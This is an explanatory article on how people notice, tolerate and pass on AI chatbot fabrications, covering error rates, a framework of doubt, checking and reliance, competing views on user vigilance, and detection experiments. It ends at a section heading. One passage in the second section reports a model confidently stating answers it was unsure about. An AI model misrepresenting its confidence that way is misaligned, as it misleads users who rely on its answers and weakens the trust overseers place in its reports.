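# How People Notice, Tolerate and Pass On AI Fabrications

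## What counts as a fabrication, and the steps between an error and its use

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sometimes state falsehoods as fact. Researchers usually call this "hallucination". A plainer word is "fabrication", meaning a false statement, source, quotation or piece of code that an AI model presents as real. Usually nobody reviews an answer before it reaches the end user, meaning the person who requests or receives it in ordinary use, not the model's developer or a paid evaluator. Whether a fabrication spreads further depends largely on that person, and researchers disagree about how reliably ordinary people stop it.

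### Fabrications and their neighbours

A typical fabrication is a court ruling that no court ever issued, complete with party names, a year and a page number. It differs from a lie, which needs someone who means to deceive. A car seller who knows about a crash and denies it is lying. An AI system that invents a ruling has no such intent, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, adds that it also lacks the awareness that would let it recognise the falsehood. An outdated fact is different again, because it was once true: a chatbot quotes last year's passport fee. In a reasoning slip the facts may be fine and a step goes wrong. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, reproduce an example in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.20 and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. The model set up the right equation and then botched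 the algebra. (The bat costs 50 cents.)

Some cases are hard to classify. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system didn't invent the story, but this still counts as a fabrication because it presented a false statement as real. Fabrication has also become harder to distinguish from lying. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. That is a failure of calibration, the match between how confident a person or system is and how often they are right. Whether an answer is a fabrication or a lie matters little to the person reading it, since an invented ruling looks the same either way.

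Many researchers define the term more broadly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions, and Ren and colleagues count any answer that is incorrect or conflicts with the user's request. A broader definition raises the measured rate, so it helps to check the definition before interpreting the percentage.

### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

A large language model, the kind of system behind these chatbots, writes by predicting the next word from statistical patterns in its training text. If someone asks it for a ruling on airline liability, the likely continuation looks like a citation, with two names separated by "v.", a volume number and a page number. If the real case appeared many times in the training text, the likeliest continuation is usually also the true one. Otherwise, the model can still produce something that looks like a citation,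 in equally smooth prose, because fluency draws on patterns across the whole language, while the truth of a citation depends on one particular record. Lamba and colleagues sort the causes by stage: gaps and biases in the data, the way training shapes what the model absorbs, and conditions at the moment of answering, such as an ambiguous prompt. Scoring can also encourage guessing, because a guess never lowers the score on a test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Letting the model search the web helps, but it can then repeat errors from the pages it finds.

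### How often it happens

No model has a single fabrication rate. The figures that developers and testing firms publish answer different questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model in September, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at the settings where the model answers fastest and reasons least. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in everyday use, because it chose conversations prone to error. The sample will also contain few fabrications of the kinds users seldom notice, since it includes only conversations in which a user noticed an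 error. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Much of the variation between tests comes from how they treat a model that declines to answer. Suppose one model faces 100 hard questions, gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10, while a more reticent model gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and declines 50. If a test subtracts wrong answers from right ones, both score 30, but the first model gives its user three times as many wrong answers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, scores recall and invention separately. Claude Fable 5, an earlier 2026 model, came first on the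 index that balances the two but only 15th on avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

An error rate can also look reassuringly low because the model often declines to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an error rate of 12.1% on a multilingual test of factual knowledge, but the model answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time. It therefore gave a definite answer to about 45% of the questions, and about 27% of those answers were wrong.

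How often models fabricate also depends on the task. The company Vectara tests models by having them summarise a document and checking for statements the document does not support, which is a different skill from recalling facts. CodingFleet, a vendor whose blog compared mid-2026 models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 second on the AA-Omniscience index but with a 12.0% fabrication rate on Vectara's test, worse than GPT-5.5's 9.3%. Well-documented subjects are safer. Shao cites a study in which only 0.6% of the references ChatGPT gave on topics of broad scientific consensus were invented, though Shao calls the evidence episodic.

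Error rates also depend on whether one counts claims or responses. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model from December 2025, Aigazine reports that 0.8% of individual claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The rate for responses can be higher because a long answer makes many claims, and a major error in any of them counts against the whole response. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying press coverage of the same model, puts its average rate at 10.9%, and lower when the model could browse the web.

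All of these are tests. The closest evidence on errors in conversations that people started for their own reasons is AuthenHallu, which Ren and colleagues built from a public archive of a million chats. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, dropped topics dominated by code or fiction, picked 400 typical conversations, and judged the 800 answers by hand. They found an error in 31.4% of all the answers, 60% of those about mathematics or dates, and 36% of those under "medical and health information".

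Those chats date from April to August 2023 and come from 25 models of that period, so the 31.4% rate doesn't tell us how often people get faulty answers today. The rate also covers more than factual errors. Of the 251 faulty answers, 157 conflicted with known facts, which is about one in five of all the answers. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request (some failed to do what the user asked), and 9 contradicted themselves. The level of agreement between annotators is more relevant today than these rates. Three trained annotators, whose whole task was to find errors, independently judged the same 200 conversations and reached only moderate agreement on which answers contained errors. End users have less time than the annotators did and usually have some other purpose.

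Even a low rate of fabrication now affects many people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, around four in ten use them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Overall, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), though some of the rise may come from a change in the wording of Pew's question.

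AI search summaries reach even more people. Six in ten adults read them, three in ten do not, and one in ten are unsure whether they have. Among people aged 18 to 29, 72% read them, according to a chart in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). This uncertainty about whether they have read one matters because people who do not know that an AI wrote a passage have no reason to apply what they have learned about AI errors.

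### From an error to its use

Several steps lie between an AI's fabrication and its use in a report or a decision about a child's medicine. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a research review from June, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish three steps that earlier studies often conflated. The first is doubt, which they call "skepticism", and it means recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. The second is checking, which means comparing the answer with other evidence, though a person may do this without finding the error. The third is reliance, which means letting the answer affect what one decides, writes or does.

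Suppose a school nurse asks a chatbot for evidence to use in a note to parents about screens and sleep. The chatbot cites a 2019 article that does not exist, giving three authors, a title, a volume number and the name of a real paediatrics journal.

The nurse might doubt the reference because something in the answer looks odd, such as an effect far larger than any she has read about. Or she might know that chatbots sometimes invent references, and distrust this one however ordinary it looks. Blanchard and colleagues call the first output-based skepticism and the second category-based skepticism. A competent fabrication gives her little reason for the output-based kind. If she has neither doubt, she puts the reference in the note, even though she has a free hour and could have exposed it in a minute.

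Suppose she doubts the reference, but the note is due in ten minutes, so she sends it without checking. With more time, she might check and still miss the error. She might ask the chatbot whether the reference is genuine and be told that it is, or search for the authors, find a real article by one of them on children's sleep, and mistake it for the one she wanted. An inspectable source, meaning a link or document she can open, would have made checking easier than a phrase such as "research shows", but she would still have had to read it.

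Finally, the check may succeed, and the nurse finds that the journal's index has no such article. She deletes the reference but keeps the claim, because it sounds right and the paragraph needs it. She has caught the fabricated source but still relied on the answer. If the claim is false, this is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. She could also have reached a good result without checking, by distrusting the chatbot and discarding its answer. But if the article had been real, the same habit would have led her to reject sound evidence, which is underreliance, or rejecting a right answer.

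In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled on a case close to the first of these failures. Air Canada's chatbot had misled a customer about bereavement fares, although the correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website. The customer could have checked easily, but a customer on an airline's site has little reason to suspect the airline's own assistant. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the company responsible.

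The steps need not come in order. A librarian may look up every reference out of routine, with no particular doubt about any of them. The framework is a way of sorting evidence, and its main use is to show how little of the evidence covers the early steps. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify, all examine reliance, six examine checking and two examine doubt. Few of them involve an organisation's own chatbot in real use. A researcher who sees only the nurse's finished note cannot tell whether she never doubted the reference or doubted it and ran out of time, and the remedies for those two failures are different. (General warnings, aimed mostly at doubt, have weak and mixed effects in the studies reviewed, while sources, which make checking cheaper, do better.)

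Chat records have the opposite gap. They capture visible scrutiny, such as a user's next message disputing an answer or asking for support for it, but they miss a search in another browser tab. Together, the steps determine the escape rate, which is the share of all answers that contain a fabrication the user does not catch. This rate can fall either because models make fewer errors or because people catch more of them.

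Research on why people defer to machines is older than chatbots. In the 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the monitoring in airliner cockpits, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. They distinguished errors of omission, where a crew misses a problem because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a crew follows an alert that other instruments contradict. In a simulator study they published with two colleagues in 1998, professional pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although its other readings were normal.

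The parallel with chatbots is useful but loose, because the pilots had the contrary evidence in front of them, while the nurse has none until she looks for it. She may not be weighing the machine against evidence at all. The newer term "cognitive surrender" fits that situation better. The researchers Shaw and Nave use it for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

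## Four views of what users can be relied on to catch

There are four views of how far end users can be relied on to catch errors. On the deference view, whose central idea is cognitive surrender, people give way to fluent machines, so human review is inherently weak. On the selective-checking view, people check when the stakes justify the effort, and leaving most answers alone is sensible. Supporters of the interface view think users catch errors when the evidence is easy to inspect. Supporters of the responsibility view want a professional or an organisation to carry the duty of checking, and would not count casual users as a safeguard. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, and several have produced evidence for a rival view.

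### The deference view

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, start from psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Ordinarily a quick answer comes to mind, and if something seems off, the person stops to think. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the AI outside the person's head. They argue that people treat its fluent, confident answers as authoritative, which weakens the sense that something is off, so the slower thinking never starts. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as with a calculator.

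People have always deferred to experts, so supporters of this view need to explain why AI is different. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw points out that a human expert knows one field, isn't always available and sometimes admits to not knowing. Those admissions prompt the listener to weigh the advice. A chatbot will answer on any subject at any hour and rarely shows doubt. (How rarely depends on the model, since some now decline a large share of hard questions.)

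The main evidence is that people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment scored 25 percentage points above the unaided group on reasoning problems when the chatbot was right, and 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. In five experiments, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro asked 3,132 people hard questions about small visual details in films. According to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news article, participants who received wrong AI advice were right a third as often and felt more than twice as sure. But few people remember the colour of a team's shirts in a film, so these participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

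"Weak by nature" also slightly overstates Shaw and Nave's claim. They call the pattern a native feature of thinking with AI, and it persisted under time pressure. But paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced the pattern, though it did not eliminate it, and Shaw and Nave describe it as a problem for design and education.

Deference can't fully explain the results of a medical experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review. Members of the public working with an AI model identified the relevant condition less often than the model did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. If they had simply adopted the model's answers, they would have been as accurate as the model.

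### The selective-checking view

Two theories older than chatbots support the idea that people check selectively and have good reason to. The first is epistemic vigilance, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues set out in 2010. People learn most of what they know from others, and anyone who believed everything would be easy to exploit. Sperber and colleagues argued that people therefore have mental mechanisms for filtering what they hear by its source (is this person competent and honest?) and its content (does it fit what I already know?).

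The other theory, information foraging, comes from Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, who developed it in the 1990s from work on how animals look for food. Just as a bird leaves a bush when it finds berries too slowly to justify staying, a person looking for information stops when another page seems unlikely to be worth the time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) draws on both theories for the idea that checking depends on how useful it is, how much effort it takes and what is at stake.

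A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss from acting on the error and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one answer in 20 is wrong, and a three-minute check catches four out of five errors. Checking is then worthwhile only if an error would be worse than losing 75 minutes. A wrong medicine dose would be, but a bad recipe substitution probably wouldn't.

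By the same arithmetic, a model can improve without reducing the number of errors that get past users. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, checking isn't worth the time unless an error would waste more than six hours. Suppose an error would waste two hours. A sensible user checks every answer from the older model and still misses an error in one answer in 100. The same user doesn't check the newer model's answers, so its one wrong answer in 100 gets through too. The newer model saves the user a lot of time, but just as many errors get through, even though it makes only a fifth as many.

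On this view, leaving an answer unchecked is not a sign of gullibility. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) summarises related research in which strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones. This may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult.

This view is weakest in assuming that users can estimate these quantities. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. People judge a source by its competence and honesty, but a chatbot may be excellent on one question and invent the answer to the next, in the same tone. A user who badly underestimates *p* will skip checks that were worth making. Another difficulty is that *L* is the loss as the user sees it. If the school nurse's note misleads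 several hundred parents, most of the harm falls on them, so she may skip a check that would be well worth making for their sake.

### The interface view

Supporters of the interface view focus on product design, which largely determines how much effort a check takes and how likely it is to succeed. In the chats that Biswas and Lin studied, about 32% of the relevant answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.3% contained a written web address. Some users who appear not to care about evidence may have had no source to open.

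The experiments behind this view suggest that how much people rely on an AI's answer depends on the kind of support it gives. Kim and colleagues had people answer factual questions with an AI application that was sometimes wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on its wrong answers when it gave sources or when the answer contained a noticeable inconsistency. When it gave only an explanation, people relied more on both right and wrong answers and asked fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

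User satisfaction is a poor guide to which designs work. When Spatharioti and colleagues compared AI search with conventional search for choosing a car, people found the AI tool more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State and Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia tested wording and checking together. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer before going on, some could click if they chose, and the rest had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, so the icon alone was not enough. Nearly half of those with the option to verify did so. Sundar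 advises users to enjoy the conversation but verify what the chatbot tells them, which assumes that ordinary people will check when they have the means.

### The responsibility view

Courts have mostly asked who had the duty to check, and less often why someone failed to. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted rulings that an AI system invented, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake about fares. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility appears to depend on how professionals and organisations verify AI output. Merely disclosing that errors are possible offers limited protection.

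Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher on algorithmic fairness, makes the theoretical case against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If that assumption is false, the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for a faulty system onto the person operating it. Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works before the public reviews the decision. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that, in practice, overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

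Green wrote about officials whose job includes reviewing a system's output. If they can't do it reliably, a passenger asking about fares seems unlikely to do better. The comparison isn't perfect, since the passenger has one answer to check and her own money at stake, while the official has a queue of other people's cases. But the passenger also has no training in how such systems fail.

The two versions of this view conflict. Making the professional who signs responsible gives that person a strong reason to check. Green worries that they may be unable to, in which case the signature only determines who takes the blame. Placing the duty on the organisation that deploys the tool avoids this problem, since the organisation can change or withdraw it. This works less well when a lawyer uses a general-purpose chatbot that nobody deployed for legal research. Either rule at least gives an injured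 person someone to claim against, which user vigilance cannot do.

### Where the views fit together

All four views could be true of the school nurse, who had little reason to doubt the article the AI invented. She might still look it up if she expected parents to change a child's treatment because of it, and a link to a missing page would reveal the problem in seconds. If she still misses it, the parents need to know who is responsible for the note.

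The views also overlap in their recommendations. Shaw and Nave suggest confidence scores, signs of uncertainty and transparent explanations, all changes to the interface, though the results on explanations give some reason to be wary of them. Improving the interface is also one way for a company to meet its responsibility. In its account of Shaw and Nave's work, Wharton Executive Education accepts that deferring to the AI may be entirely rational on structured tasks where the AI is more accurate, as supporters of selective checking would expect.

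Because of this overlap, a low rate of checking does little to show which view is right. Biswas and Lin found visible scrutiny in 28.7% of users' replies to checkable answers. That figure is consistent with both the view that people surrender and the view that most answers don't merit a check. To tell the views apart, researchers need to know which errors people miss and under what conditions.

### Six questions on which they part

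**Do people notice errors unprompted?** Blanchard and colleagues note that people in cooperative conversation seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine or contained minor or major fabrications, with or without a warning. This kind of study can test whether people tell the answers apart when asked to judge them, but not whether they would notice errors while busy with something else. If people routinely miss errors that contradict things they know, that would support the deference view. If they catch those and miss only errors outside their knowledge, ignorance is enough to explain the misses, and easier access to evidence looks like the better remedy.

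**Does wording outweigh knowledge?** Participants in Liao and Sundar's study found false health information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy, more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. But a pleasant manner doesn't always mislead. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible during a difficult quiz. Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and found no consistent advantage for truth. That result counts against epistemic vigilance, but the researchers chose theories that each participant was uncertain about, so it doesn't show how people with firm knowledge would respond. A more direct test would present the same false claim in two tones to experts and novices. Epistemic vigilance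 would gain support if the experts ignored the tone and lose it if tone swayed both groups equally.

**Is following a wrong answer a mistake?** Shaw and Nave counted participants as surrendering whenever they consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer, even if they had thought hard and found it convincing. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a 25-point gain from the right ones and a 15-point loss from the wrong ones leave people 5 points better off on average than without AI. If those effects held at other error rates, access to the chatbot would help on average until more than 60% of its answers were wrong. Nave sets a stricter standard, that a good system should help when it is right and do no harm when it is wrong. The selective-checking view would be stronger if evidence showed that people who follow the chatbot do better overall than they would by using the same time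 to check its answers, and weaker if a quick, easy check would have prevented most of the losses.

The selective-checking view is most open to refutation on its prediction that people check more when the stakes are higher. Shaw and Nave's results with payments offer some support, but participants also received feedback, so the effect of the stakes alone is unclear. Researchers could vary the consequences of an error while keeping the difficulty of checking constant. A steep rise in checking as the stakes increased would support the selective-checking view and encourage those who want professionals to face penalties. If checking did not change, penalties would do more to compensate victims than to prevent errors. Some people might also check almost everything and others almost nothing, whatever the stakes, which neither the deference view nor the selective-checking view would explain well.

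**Do later readers catch what the first user missed?** If three successive readers each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a fabrication, about a third of fabrications would survive all three. Real readers probably aren't independent, because what fooled the first may fool the next, and each may assume that someone has already checked. But people may be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that promoted a conspiracy theory changed participants' beliefs but had little effect on the mock social media posts they wrote. If later readers catch most errors, casual users matter less as a safeguard, and assigning the duty to anyone in particular is less urgent. If errors survive several readers, the responsibility view is much stronger.

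**Do aids work in real use?** People who believe they are testing a health assistant may be more willing to press a verification button than people who just want an answer. Those who press an optional button may also have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may not have caused their lower trust. To support the interface view, trials in working products would need to show that users act on fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If users ignored the links and buttons, or the aids only made them distrust every answer, that would weaken the view and strengthen the case for moving the duty to catch errors away from users.

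## Whether people notice errors they were not told to look for

A reader may have reason to doubt a chatbot's answer if it conflicts with something they know, contradicts itself, sounds implausible, or fails when they try to use it. These cues depend on the reader and the task as well as the error, so one reader may immediately notice an error that another has no way to detect.

### What gives a fabrication away

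Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and reading that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a study of poems by members of two community groups about environmental change. The study did not measure memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary was well written, and Illingworth could not have spotted the error from the summary alone if the paper had been somebody else's.

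Readers can notice a self-contradiction without outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues describe one in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Their AI application answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. It then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half. None of the 12 right answers with explanations contradicted themselves, but only three of the 12 wrong ones did, so a reader who rejected only self-contradictory answers would still accept nine wrong ones.

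Implausibility is less dependable, because some true statements sound invented (octopuses have three hearts) and a competent fabrication sounds ordinary.

Errors are harder to overlook when they make something fail in use. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) quotes a computer engineering student who received code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. The code looked correct but didn't work, and the student could discover this by running it, without first understanding what was wrong. Most prose isn't tested this way, so a school nurse's note to parents can cite an invented article without any visible failure.

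### Subtle errors and glaring ones

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the size of an error matters. GPT-3.5 wrote three answers to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions. One answer was genuine, one contained minor fabrications and one contained major ones. For the colour of the sun seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor fabrication was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

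In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each rated 18 answers, six each of three kinds, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw, beside every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Judged inaccurate, no warning | Judged inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9% | 8% |
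| Minor fabrication | 3.3 | 3.1 | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrication | 2.6 | 2.3 | 48% | 57% |

Without the warning, people called a quarter of the minor fabrications inaccurate, were unsure about another quarter and accepted the rest. They called minor fabrications inaccurate almost three times as often as genuine answers, so they could tell the two apart, though not well. Nahar and colleagues describe this group's detection as at or below chance, which is a little harsh because people could also say they were unsure, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison.

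Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer before rating it. The warning led them to dislike fabrications more often, but did not significantly affect likes or shares.

Nahar and colleagues got GPT-3.5, an older model, to fabricate by presenting the task as a game. The accidental errors of a 2026 model may look quite different, and are probably closer to the minor fabrications than to the neon green sun. The results also depend on the choice of questions. One minor fabrication was that Napoleon was notably short for his time, which many people already believe. In such cases, readers' existing beliefs support the fabrication.

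Nahar and colleagues also told all participants that the texts were machine-generated and could include fabrications, so even the group without the warning probably had some notice. People who were neither told this nor asked to rate accuracy would presumably catch fewer fabrications.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

When people catch more errors, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may just be saying "false" more often. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two explanations. Suppose three readers each judge 100 false answers and 100 true ones.

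| Reader | False answers called false | True answers called false | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 31 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Cara | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Let *H* be the share of false answers that a reader calls false, and *F* the share of true answers that the reader calls false. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

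where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means a better ability to tell true from false. A higher *c* means more reluctance to say "false".

Ben catches more than twice as many false answers as Ann, but he is no better at telling false answers from true ones. He is more willing than Ann to call an answer false, so he also rejects 24 more true answers than she does. Like Ben, Cara favors neither "true" nor "false", but she is better at telling true answers from false ones.

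Ann's reluctance may still suit her circumstances. If only one answer in 20 is false, about 90% of her verdicts will be right, compared with 69% of Ben's and 84% of Cara's, even though she misses most of the errors. Whether the higher accuracy is worth the missed errors depends on how much harm those errors do.

The warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment led people to call more of the fabrications inaccurate without calling more of the genuine answers inaccurate. *d′*, a measure of how well people told the two apart, rose from about 0.7 to 0.9 for minor fabrications and from about 1.3 to 1.6 for major ones, calculated from the group averages.

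### When the reader is busy with something else

Pak and colleagues' study was closer to ordinary use. Of their 196 students, 120 took a hard multiple-choice quiz with help from a simulated chatbot. These students believed they were trying out a new system and were told to get the best mark they could. Nine of the chatbot's 30 answers were made up. For example, it credited Hearst Castle in California to Giancarlo Fabbroni, a struggling Italian immigrant, when the architect was Julia Morgan. Each made-up answer matched one of the question's four options, so a student who chose that option had apparently believed the chatbot.

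Pak and colleagues measured how well students distinguished a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, based on whether they agreed with them. On this measure of sensitivity, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, students scored 0.79 with a neutral chatbot and 0.80 with a polite one. The researchers also measured bias, the students' overall tendency to accept or reject answers, and found that those using the polite chatbot were more cautious about accepting what it told them.

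The sensitivity scores are hard to reconcile with the quiz results. The polite group's reported agreement rates are 62% when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. If these were shares of the 21 right answers and nine inventions, the group could have scored at most 67% on the quiz, even if it had chosen the right option every time it rejected an invention, but it scored 69%. The figures fit if they are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, students accepted about six of the nine inventions from the polite chatbot and seven or eight from the neutral one. Recalculated this way, *d′* is roughly 0.8 for the polite group and 0.4 for the neutral group, both lower than Ann's.

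Politeness may have helped students catch one or two more fabrications per quiz. Students with the polite chatbot also found the quiz more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues suggest that they paid closer attention. Either way, students missed most of the fabrications, even though they saw after each question whether they had answered correctly and so had repeated chances to learn that the chatbot made mistakes.

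The students had little knowledge they could use to challenge the chatbot's answers. Those without a chatbot got only 39% of the questions right, so following its answers, including the invented ones, raised scores by about 30 percentage points. Unless students could tell which answers were wrong, accepting nearly all of them was a good way to get a high mark.

People sometimes sense a problem and accept the answer anyway. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers while 77 people ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip. They chose these tasks because people would judge the answers against common sense in the first, the article in the second and information they could look up in the third. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling,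 copying and pasting.

People who let few errors into their final work tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they pasted. Those who let in many tended to skip the initial reading, paste whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over an error and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the error.

Reading the task first may help people notice errors. When an AI summarizes an article, for example, only someone who has read the article can notice where the summary departs from it. But these are correlations, and conscientious people may both read first and catch errors for other reasons, so making everyone read first might help less than the correlations suggest.

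### What subject knowledge adds

Students can be very good at catching errors in a subject they have studied. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions to mechanics and electromagnetism problems, two right and two wrong. Students accepted the wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected the right ones 21.1% of the time. That gives a *d′* of about 2.2, slightly better than Cara's, with a bias towards rejecting solutions.

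These students knew they were supposed to judge the solutions, and they saw only two wrong ones. Students who used AI more frequently did worse. This may be because frequent use weakens people's judgement or because students who find the subject difficult use AI more, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Economics students did far worse on a similar assignment. Dang and Nguyen's *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* describes coursework in a second-year econometrics course at a UK business school that asked students to identify errors in answers by ChatGPT-3.5. Only about 20% of the 211 students succeeded, despite having time, course materials and a mark at stake. Their *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* reports that students with stronger academic records and those more sceptical of AI did better. The difference in tasks probably explains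 much of the gap. An engineering student could solve the physics problem and compare the result with the AI's choice, whereas the economics students had to find what was wrong in an explanation of material they were still learning.

Specialists can notice errors that don't show in the writing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers, at first without a list of errors to look for. All ten identified some kind of incorrect answer, and three noted answers that got basic scientific principles wrong or conflated technical concepts. A newcomer who doesn't know that two terms differ has no reason to question an answer that treats them as the same.

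Doctors missed many errors in their own field when replying to patients. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PCMedProject, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). All but one physician sent at least one faulty reply, according to *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* (Medical Economics). *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and that 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

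Some of those errors were potentially harmful omissions, which are especially hard to notice because nothing on the page conflicts with what the doctor knows. The doctor has to think of what is missing. The simulation also put no patients at risk, and doctors might take more care with real ones.

Lack of knowledge explains the physicians' misses less well than it explains those of the students in Pak and colleagues' study. This gives some support to the view that people defer to fluent machines, although reading 18 messages in a row could also have tired physicians who weren't deferring. None of these studies tested experts and novices on the same errors, so we can't tell from them how much expertise helps people notice errors. Blanchard and colleagues also point to evidence from management consulting that even experts may struggle to identify which tasks an AI system is likely to do badly.

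### What people report noticing

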